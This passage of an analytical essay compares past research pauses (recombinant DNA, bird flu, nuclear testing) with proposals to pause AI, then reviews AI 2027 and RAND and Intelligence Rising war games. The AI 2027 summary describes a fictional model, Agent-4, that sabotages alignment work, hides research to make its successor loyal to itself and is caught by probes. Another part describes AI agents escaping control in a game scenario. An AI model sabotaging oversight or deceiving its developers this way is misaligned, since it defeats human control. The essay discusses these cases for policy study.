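Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". It lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work behind physical and biological barriers. But two of the leaders who had signed the letter, James Watson and Stanley Cohen, voted against the conference's final document, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015).

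The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, took another sixteen months to turn these recommendations into detailed guidelines. The NIH (1976) released them on 23 June, and they took effect the same day. They were stricter than Asilomar's recommendations, requiring airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers in laboratories doing the riskiest permitted experiments. At first the guidelines bound only research that the NIH supported, but other federal agencies later adopted them, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). They never became law. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* recounts that members of Congress introduced twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, none of which passed. The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines because he could revise them easily.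 In January 1979, the NIH eased the precautions for *E. coli* after experiments with it had done no harm.

Researchers complied partly because the NIH funded the vast majority of the work and could stop paying, and because they were used to taking guidance from its committees. The people who called for the pause included Cohen and Herbert Boyer, whose methods had made the experiments easy and who had a lot to gain from doing them. Researchers also gave up little by complying, since the pause covered two types of experiment, everyone stopped together, and the scientists whose letter began the pause also used it to request the meeting that would end it. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, adds that the scientists wanted the research to go ahead and did not want outsiders to write the rules.

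Commercial interests were already beginning to complicate matters. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer's efforts to commercialize it led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes the races that followed, in which a team at the University of California, San Francisco broke the rules while cloning insulin. Accounts differ on why the few private laboratories of the time complied. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, say that companies did so voluntarily, whereas the National Library of Medicine says that federal agencies compelled them. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would suit later disputes, which he described as often "beset with economic self-interest".

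### Transmissible bird flu

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December a US advisory board recommended that the two teams publish without the details that would let others repeat the work. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days.

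The researchers stopped for a year, during which the Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could publish, and the US government issued a policy for reviewing risky biological research that it funded. On 23 January 2013 the researchers ended their pause, but only for countries that had settled their rules. US-funded laboratories had to wait until the US health department published its funding criteria in February.

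The dispute returned in 2014, after a series of accidents at US government laboratories. On 14 July a group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, called for a halt to experiments that might create pandemic germs until someone had assessed the risks properly. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It could only ask researchers with other funding to stop. Officials soon exempted some projects, and the funding pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a special review for such proposals. Congress passed no law, and foreign laboratories with their own funds could continue.

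### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, followed the biologists' example in 2017 by holding a conference on AI principles at Asilomar. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* calls the choice of place "no coincidence". On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose it if the developers did not agree quickly. They also called for new regulators, audits and the tracking of large computing clusters.

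More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Most of the signers in 2023 had no training run to stop, unlike the people who asked for a pause in 1974, who would have to stop their own work. Even the signers' support was weak. Astral Codex Ten calls the letter a watered-down compromise, and reports that the organisers of that year's debate could not find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway.

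No leading company announced a pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing a schedule and did not offer to let anyone verify it. Google was training its Gemini model by May and released it in December. In 2026, Amodei still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense.

Musk had registered a new AI company thirteen days before the letter's date. He announced it in July and released its chatbot, Grok, in November. Another signer, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, released a language model in April. Neither model was as capable as GPT-4, so both men could say they had kept to the letter's terms, though Musk was plainly trying to catch up. Bengio turned to safety research and later led an international scientific report on AI risks that governments had commissioned.

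Much of what governments did about AI in 2023 was under way before the letter. The European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and by December 2022 member states had agreed that it should cover general-purpose systems. The US standards agency published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. Britain's white paper on AI came out on 29 March, too soon after the letter to be a response to it. ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?* mentions the American framework and the British paper in its discussion of the letter, and quotes industry figures who doubted that anyone could enforce a pause.

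The clearest response came from the European Parliament, where a dozen members working on the AI Act published their own letter on 17 April. They called parts of the original alarmist, but shared some of its concerns and asked for a world summit on AI. Britain held one at Bletchley in November. Seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July, and on 30 October President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government. The pause letter may have hastened these steps, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed politicians as well as the signers, so governments would probably have acted without it. None of the steps stopped a training run, and President Trump revoked the reporting order in January 2025.

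On 30 March 2023, eight days after the open letter calling for a pause, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority was enforcing privacy law after a data leak on 20 March, not responding to the letter. It also objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages and had shown no legal basis for training on personal data. ChatGPT returned on 28 April after OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The regulator used existing powers to act within ten days of the leak, but its order interrupted the use of only one product in one country, and OpenAI could continue training elsewhere.

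### How far the comparisons hold

| Pause | Call | Commitment | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | 2 April 1954 | 31 October 1958, after 4 years 7 months | 10 October 1963, after another 4 years 11 months |
| Recombinant DNA | 26 July 1974 | Same day, by the signers | 23 June 1976, after 1 year 11 months, for NIH-funded work |
| Bird flu, voluntary stop | 20 January 2012 | Same day, by the signers | February 2013, after 13 months, for US-funded work |
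| Bird flu, funding pause | 14 July 2014 | 17 October 2014, after 3 months | Same day for new grants; lasting rules on 19 December 2017, after another 3 years 2 months |
| Open letter on AI | 22 March 2023 | None | None requiring a pause |

Scientists who called for earlier pauses could commit to them the same day because they were stopping their own experiments. In 2014, the US government could bind other researchers to a pause within three months because it was funding them. No agency has similar financial control over frontier AI companies, which raise most of their money privately.

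A handful of companies in the United States and China could stop most frontier training, much as three governments could stop nearly all nuclear tests in 1958, so the number of developers is not the main obstacle. But the companies would give up far more money than the biologists who paused gene-splicing. The biologists lost seven months of certain experiments, whereas a company that stops training risks a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

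Checking compliance with an AI pause would also be harder than checking for nuclear tests in the air, which instruments can detect from far away. Outsiders can see a large data centre but not whether its chips are training a new model. Negotiators in Geneva had a similar problem with underground tests, because they could not always distinguish a bomb from an earthquake with distant instruments. Each side needed inspectors to be sure, and Khrushchev refused to admit them.

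Asilomar's organisers excluded military questions from the conference. Governments dealt with those separately in the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later. The treaty has no verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Generals in Washington and Moscow had pressed for more nuclear tests throughout the testing moratorium. Their successors would have similar reasons to want stronger AI, particularly for hacking.

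The nuclear testing moratorium is a better guide to an AI pause agreed between governments than Asilomar, which AI researchers often invoke. The moratorium suggests that an agreement would take years and would cover only what outsiders can check, such as the largest training runs. Developers would put their effort into smaller runs and better methods, much as weapons designers moved their tests underground.

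### Could a temporary pause become permanent?

Companies and investors would fight a six-month pause much harder if they expected it to last for decades. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*) raised the possibility that a pause could last that long in the 2023 debate. According to Astral Codex Ten, his examples include the ban on above-ground nuclear tests and the long stagnation of nuclear power. The test ban is the weaker example, because the 1958 moratorium collapsed well before the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated a permanent treaty.

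Nuclear power fits the worry better, but people exaggerate the American case. Dozens of reactors that were already planned or under construction when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was founded in 1975 opened over the next two decades. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is therefore wrong to say that the commission kept any plant from being built until 2023. But new orders nearly stopped, and total capacity has barely changed since about 1990. Strict regulation was one cause, along with cost overruns, slower growth in electricity demand and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

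Germany's experience is closer to what Barnett fears. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, the German government put its plans to extend the life of its reactors on hold for three months and took the oldest ones offline. By the end of June parliament had voted to close all the reactors, and the last shut down in 2023. But the pause gave an opportunity to an anti-nuclear movement that was already long-standing. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and the government had weakened it only in 2010.

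David Manheim, a policy researcher who favoured regulation in the debate, accepted that restrictions might delay advanced AI by a decade, but he did not believe a policy would stay in place indefinitely once everyone agreed it was irrelevant. Alexander thought a treaty was more likely to go unsigned or fail. He argued that as computing got cheaper, a lasting ban would have to cover people's laptops, and the public would stop supporting it. He conceded that Californians a century ago would have been surprised by how effectively their state came to prevent house building.

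The biologists' pauses ended because researchers wanted to get back to work and officials could write rules they were willing to accept. AI companies would press at least as hard to resume, and with far more money. But the evidence that reassured people about gene-splicing came from experiments done under precautions, and a pause in training would prevent the equivalent experiments on stronger models. If the pause could end only once developers had proved such models safe, it might last a very long time. A fixed end date would make the pause easier to end, although Germany's three-month limit made no difference once most politicians wanted the reactors closed.

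## Written scenarios in which Washington orders a slowdown

The German government could take reactors offline within days in 2011 because it already regulated them. Washington does not license training runs, so a scenario in which it orders a slowdown has to explain where it gets the authority. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project published that April, works out an answer month by month. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its invented Chinese rival, DeepCent, and splits into two endings in October 2027. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

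### From a leaked memo to a vote

In September 2027, a model called Agent-4 does most of OpenBrain's research, including alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. When staff add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, which suggests the model may have been sabotaging the work. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover when its tasks give it no reason to have them. Either finding could be a fluke. The safety team wants to go back to the previous model, but DeepCent is only two months behind, and managers don't want to lose their lead over circumstantial evidence.

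In October someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China. Only the White House can stop OpenBrain, because the company already has a defence contract. Officials expand the contract to create an Oversight Committee of company managers and government representatives. They also consider replacing the chief executive, but back off when employees protest. The chief executive proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The scenario's endings diverge at the committee's vote. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead of accepting the compromise.

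After the vote, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but cuts off the shared memory that its copies use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside experts. They question isolated copies until the answers contradict each other, and discover that Agent-4 has been hiding research that would let it make its successor loyal to itself. The company shuts Agent-4 down only after this discovery. By the end of the month, it has trained Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 still speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so the result is a large step backwards followed by something closer to pacing than to a pause.

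### Taking the computing power and dealing with China

In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to close the AI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals. They are the only developers that stop, and the aim is to speed up OpenBrain. They sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%.

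The takeover is less forceful than it sounds. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in their footnotes that the rivals' leaders choose not to sue, accept token payments and receive positions in the merged organisation, and that the takeover would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if they resisted. The explanation leaves out the shareholders, who could sue over a token payment even if the chief executives accepted it.

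China had already tried to open arms control talks in August, but American diplomats ignored the attempt. By December DeepCent has caught up in capability, but it has only a fifth of OpenBrain's computing power and expects to fall behind again. Beijing therefore wants both sides to slow down, and considers going to war if it can't get that. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Engineers in both countries think they could verify a deal, but neither government trusts the methods or wants to appear to be giving in, so the talks produce nothing. In February 2028 the President decides to try to win outright.

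The United States and China reach a treaty in July, three months after OpenBrain has built superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best people at everything. Their AI systems negotiate it, and the Chinese one secretly betrays its own government. Both countries agree to replace their chips with new ones that can run only AI that obeys the treaty.

| Step in the story | Date | Time since the leak |
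|---|---|---|
| Committee formed, vote, Agent-4 shut down | October 2027 | Less than a month |
| Rivals' computing power taken over | November 2027 | About 1 month |
| Talks with China fail | December 2027 | About 2 months |
| Superintelligence built | April 2028 | About 6 months |
| Treaty agreed | July 2028 | About 9 months |
| Chip replacement under way | August 2028 | About 10 months |

The quick vote is believable, because the White House only has to amend a contract and persuade ten people. Merging six companies in a month is much harder to believe. The treaty takes seven months from the failed talks, about a quarter of the time the first strategic arms limits took. Human diplomats have already failed to reach an agreement, so the treaty depends on superhuman negotiators rescuing the talks.

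### Caveats, revisions and critics

*AI 2027* is meant as a forecast. Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them. They then needed several attempts to find a hopeful branch from the same starting point. The slowdown ending is therefore a guess at how people could stay in control, not a forecast of what would probably follow a leak. They call its technical assumptions optimistic. They also think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch a model like Agent-4, in which case there would be no memo to leak.

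The forecasters' dates have also moved. When the scenario came out, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AI to match people at most work, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. One milestone they track is the automated coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the vote would come 33 to 43 months after publication instead of 30. The committee would then vote in 2028, during a presidential campaign, when a leak would cause a bigger uproar and a quiet deal with five company heads would be harder to arrange.

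The same update found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which happens in mid-2026 in the scenario. According to the update, the group's forecasts now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so a shorter timeline is not evidence of whether a government would step in.

Critics of the group's treatment of politics have mostly focused on the sequel. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, with superintelligence arriving in 2040 instead of 2030. One reader objected that it assumes American leaders will have accepted the safety community's view of AI by 2028. This reader thought most politicians see AI and China as separate subjects. The reader also asked why the government doesn't simply take over the companies, since that would be an easy election promise. *AI 2027*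 includes a government takeover, so this second objection counts more against the sequel.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan avoids the hardest part of the bargaining. Beijing would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. A deal that kept America well ahead would look to Beijing like containment. This explains well why the December talks in *AI 2027* might fail. It also makes the July treaty look too convenient, because the AI negotiators find terms that give both governments practically everything they want. Kokotajlo did not claim that anyone would follow the new plan. He told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that is "probably not going to listen".

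### The scramble

A 2026 LessWrong post about what its author calls "the scramble" begins with a president already frightened by the prospect of superintelligence. He summons the heads of the AI companies and his security advisers to an emergency meeting. He asks whether the companies can slow down, and some of the executives admit they have no good plan for it because their competitors might undercut them. He also asks whether China would slow down too, and what happens if it won't.

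The author expects such a moment to resemble the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted thirteen days and in which Kennedy relied on about fifteen advisers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, took three years to negotiate and two more to come into force. In the post, the rushed response leads to a rough interim deal with China, which allows time to build something better. The author guesses that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the Americans had stopped, close to the 12 months in Gan's example.

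An interim deal would have to rely on whatever methods of checking compliance were ready and trusted at the time, such as spies, satellites, inspectors and export records. The author therefore wants people to work now on counting chips through the supply chain, detecting data centres by their heat and writing rules for inspections, and thinks elaborate cryptographic proofs can wait. Washington would also need experienced arms negotiators and a clear idea of what it would do without a deal. The author estimates that fewer than 100 people work full time on checking what frontier developers do, and that the number might grow a hundredfold or more once a president took an interest.

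Some parts of enforcing a slowdown may be easier than they sound. One commenter suggested sending inspectors to check that no large data centre has the networking equipment needed for pretraining. They could do this by eye, without seeing anybody's secrets, although companies could still use the chips for smaller experiments. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* points out that AI companies already keep logs of their experiments and often record employees' screens, so a government could ask for read-only access. That would work well at known sites, but not at secret ones.

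The commenters were less sure about the president. One thought the main thing missing was someone powerful who would decide to start a pause and would face no opposition, and doubted that President Trump would do it.

Another commenter argued that it is simpler and more robust to pause now than to agree to pause later "and then do it at just the right moment". They added that a pause that begins when dangerous capabilities are close is more fragile, because a cheater is nearer to reaching them. The author replied that there is no political will for a pause now, and that working with recent models has taught researchers useful things.

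The commenter is right that a later pause would be hard to time. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder moved by more than a year within three months, and a president would have less time than he does to study the question. It is also easy to drop a promise to stop later, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Pausing now would be simpler, but that does not give any president a reason to do it. Until one has a reason, preparing for the meeting is useful whether the pause should come now or later, because a pause that began tomorrow would need the same inspectors.

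### Four starting points

Barnett and Scher describe four scenarios in which responses to a pause might differ greatly. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries jointly build an off switch for AI development and eventually use it. In the "US National Project", Washington races to build advanced AI itself and to control everyone else's. In "Light-Touch", private companies are in charge and face little regulation, roughly as they do now. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects.

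If the memo about Agent-4 leaked under Light-Touch, Congress could hold hearings, but OpenBrain's managers would decide whether to stop, and the other companies would keep training. Officials running a national project could stop it themselves, but they would have to admit that their best hope of beating China was unsafe, and they might well classify the memo before anyone could leak it. Under Threat of Sabotage, a leak might lead Beijing to attack OpenBrain's data centres before a committee could vote. If an off switch existed, governments would already have inspectors in place when the memo leaked, and would mainly argue about whether the evidence was strong enough to use the switch.

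| Scenario | What triggers a slowdown | Speed | Coercion | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Leaked evidence about one model | Vote within a month, treaty after nine | A contract, then a takeover that rivals accept | Asks for a mutual slowdown and is refused at first |
| The scramble | A frightened president | Days or weeks to a rough plan | Companies sign a charter, under some pressure | Partner in an interim deal |
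| Off Switch and Halt | Governments agree that the danger is too great | Fast, but only after years of building | Binding limits on all developers | Has to take part |
| US National Project | Officials conclude that their own project is too dangerous | Fast inside the project | Government control of American developers | The rival to beat |
| Light-Touch | A company's own decision | Up to each company | Very little | A competitor |
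| Threat of Sabotage | Fear of a rival country's progress | As fast as an attack | Threats and attacks between countries | Makes threats and receives them |

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as low only in Off Switch and Halt, the scenario they favour. Their ratings depend on their belief that superintelligence built soon would escape control by default. They don't expect Light-Touch to last, because governments will want more say as AI becomes important to their armed forces. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* follows that path, starting in something like Light-Touch and becoming a national project by November. The memo therefore leaks before the government takes charge, and the President decides how to treat China afterwards.

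### Changing one assumption at a time

Changing one assumption in a scenario, keeping the others and working out what follows can show whether the ending depends on that assumption. In *AI 2027*, the obvious one to change is that the five rival companies cooperate. In the altered version, their leaders would refuse to sell, and the courts would block the takeover until the summer of 2028.

In this variation, the leak, the committee and the vote are unchanged, but OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing power instead of 50%. Other American companies have 50% between them, and they keep training because the committee's authority comes from OpenBrain's contract and does not cover them. OpenBrain alone gives up progress by slowing down, and one of the others may build its own version of Agent-4 with no committee to stop it.

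China's position changes too. In the original, OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power in December, so Beijing fears an insurmountable American lead and asks for a mutual slowdown. Without the takeover, OpenBrain has only twice as much, and the two companies' models are about equally good. Beijing might still worry about the other American companies, but it has less reason to ask for a deal and much less reason to threaten a war. Washington has more reason to want a deal, since the President can no longer count on OpenBrain to pull ahead. The talks might go better or worse than in the original, but they could not lead to the July treaty in the same way. The hopeful ending therefore depends on whether five executives consent, which the scenario covers in a few sentences and a footnote.

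The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead puts two American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain. It also questions whether OpenBrain could shut Agent-4 down as easily as it does in the original. Because both changes are made at once, a reader can't tell which one caused a different outcome. Separating their effects would require four versions: the original, two with one change each, and one with both.

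The version with both changes would still be worth writing, because assumptions can affect each other. A company one month behind OpenBrain has much more to lose by selling its chips than one nine months behind, so closer competition also makes the five executives less likely to cooperate. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since five assumptions with two settings each would take 32 stories. It makes more sense to change each assumption alone first, then combine those that plausibly influence each other, such as the size of the lead and the rivals' willingness to sell.

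## Role-play exercises with officials and AI experts

The writer of a scenario decides whether the five rival executives sell their computing power. In a tabletop exercise, people play the decision-makers in an invented crisis, so someone playing an executive can refuse to sell. Officials, analysts and AI researchers have played hundreds of games about advanced AI. In most of them, the organisers presented a crisis and let the players decide whether to stop anything.

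Most exercises follow the same order. The organisers assign roles and brief the players, who spend the first turn discussing what to do. The organisers then describe what happened next, usually a worsening of the situation, and the players decide again. A facilitator leads the discussion and a notetaker records it. Some games also need an adjudicator, who uses judgment, fixed rules or dice to decide whether each move succeeds. In a debrief at the end, the players reconsider their choices.

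### A session of Robot Insurgency

RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs a series of games called Day After AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. The players typically play the part of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who agree on advice for the President. Girven, a researcher at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play summed across all players. At two hours a run, that is 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total number of players in the hundreds.

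*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players need no preparation. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and opens the meeting. Each player represents the interests of one office on the committee but doesn't have to imitate the person who holds it.

An expert then briefs the committee on a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, consider courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and discuss what to recommend to the President.

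The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world, have taken over factories, and do not communicate or reveal what they want. The committee has to decide again, and the facilitator then asks the players how they now view their first recommendations. In some sessions the players also discuss what the government could have done to prevent the crisis.

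RAND's designers write both turns of the exercise in advance, so even if a committee ordered every American company to stop training models in the first turn, the agents would still have spread by the second. The exercise can therefore show what people ask for in a crisis, but not whether a pause would have helped.

### What the American committees wanted

In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists had attacked, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The players thought these responses were incompatible, since it would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its help.

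Before they knew who was responsible, the groups looked for steps that would make sense in any case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Once they knew that AI agents were to blame, every group wanted to attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. Every group also said that having a back channel to Beijing before such a crisis began would help.

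The players wanted to shut down infected machines too, but doubted that the government could do it. Officials would have to know which machines were where and get help from the manufacturers, some of which were abroad. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, and others raised concerns about security and civil rights.

All of this would stop systems already in use. Smith and colleagues record no decision to stop or slow the training of new models. In every run, at least some players wanted AI development to continue because they expected to need AI to defend against attacks by AI.

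The type of crisis explains much of this. A pause in training could not recall agents that had already spread, and it works over months, while the committee was advising on the next few days. The designers also asked players about blame, the immediate response and how to prevent further attacks. Players could have proposed a pause in answer to the last question, but nobody had to accept or reject one.

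A scenario called Two Moonshots comes closer to the question. Another report, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), summarises six runs of it. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for support.

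Players often recommended investing more money and relaxing energy regulations, and some even suggested giving companies access to classified data. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about the danger to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente, an understanding between rivals. This was the closest the committees came to slowing down, but an entente is not a pause, and Predd and colleagues do not say how many players favoured it.

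Players disagreed largely about the value of reaching AGI first. Those who thought the first country to get there would gain an advantage over the others wanted faster and more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players' choices also depended on how dangerous they thought winning would be, so the same committee could give opposite advice depending on who attended.

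*Infinite Potential*, a third RAND report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus has caused a pandemic, and several governments and other groups are racing to get similar weapons. Even then, the players did not rush to restrict AI. They debated whether it was more useful to restrict AI models or to focus on the people who might misuse them. The capability they wanted most was better biological surveillance and early warning. Girven announced that a report on another scenario, Cyber Surprise, would follow.

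These crises all begin after something has gone wrong in the outside world. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a game in Washington that began inside a company, with ambiguous intelligence that a frontier developer might have lost control of its AI. According to its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), players took roles such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government, then had to deal with signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese discovery of AGI. One player, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover everything. Officials in that position would probably spend their first days finding out what had happened rather than ordering companies to stop.

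### When the government has funded the developer

RAND Europe worked with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, to run exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 officials playing members of the cabinet. In the scenario, criminals are using an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government has publicly supported and funded the model's developer.

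The ministers had more influence over this developer than the US government has over most American developers, but using it would be embarrassing because they would be admitting that their oversight had failed and damaging a company in which the country had invested money and prestige. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on a voluntary risk assessment from the company they might need to restrain. Some of their proposals would restrict access to FlowGPT, which would limit the use of an existing model but not stop the training of the next one.

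In the second turn, another developer released an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. It was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safeguards. If a government had acted against its own leading AI company in the first turn, criminals could have used the new model instead an hour later. The usual objection to a unilateral pause is that rivals will keep developing AI. Open-weight models add a difficulty, because even if a rival company agrees to stop training, nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

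The players also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They thought international cooperation was necessary but found the negotiations too slow to help during the crisis. The officials had stronger evidence of harm than the five governments that issue a joint statement in Ruby's story, but still had trouble deciding what kind of problem they faced.

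To close some of the gaps, the players wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance and build their own capacity to test models. Shamir and colleagues add that public funding and government contracts would give officials leverage to demand information. A minister could make providing that information a condition of a grant long before any crisis, when the demand would be much less awkward to make.

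### Racing and cheating in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began developing in 2018, puts players on rival sides, whereas all the players in the RAND games are on the same side. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu.

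Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything it thinks of, and divides its research effort between different AI technologies. The most advanced is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams commit to their moves before seeing anyone else's, and may keep some secret. The facilitator then works out the results, taking into account each team's money and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. A team that deploys the most advanced AI must roll dice to find out whether the AI is safe.

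A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, said they had tried hard to make a shorter version and "it just doesn't work". RAND's two-hour format is easier for busy officials to fit in, but it leaves no time for players to face the consequences of a broken promise.

When research was public, the company teams almost always raced. They told governments that safety was important, then tended to leave their own safety research until late or try to get governments to pay for it. Governments mostly reacted to the problems of the previous generation of AI. In quite a few games, the team that was behind near the end launched an attack to stop the leader. Attacks on the supply of chips slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made conflict more likely.

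Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. After such an agreement, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was easier if the teams had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated.

That does not mean that most teams were dishonest. Suppose that four teams sign, and each has an 80% chance of keeping its word, whatever the others do. The chance that all four comply is

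0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

If each team were honest in four games out of five, at least one would cheat in 59% of games. Adding signatories makes the problem worse unless the new ones are very reliable or easy to monitor.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in role-play games, pausing AI development before anyone reached AGI frequently led to better outcomes, because it gave the players time to check that their systems were safe. But no team that was ready to deploy the most advanced AI delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game, often to people who knew a lot about AI risk.

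Timing may explain the difference, since a team that pauses early gives up an advantage it doesn't yet have, while a team with the finished system can win the game by using it. If real companies behave similarly, a "surgical" pause just before AI becomes dangerous would be the hardest kind to achieve, because the temptation to continue is greatest then. The result gives some support to the reader of the LessWrong post on the scramble who thought pausing now would be simpler than pausing at just the right moment. But it doesn't show that an early pause is likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such caution "perhaps less realistic" and don't count how many games included it.

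The games also cast doubt on the takeover in *AI 2027*. When the American team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator could require extra dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. Partnerships between the government and companies were more common, and the companies often kept the final say over deployment. Players very rarely invoked the Defense Production Act, the law behind the fictional takeover. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the companies were powerful enough to avoid it by the late stages of a game.

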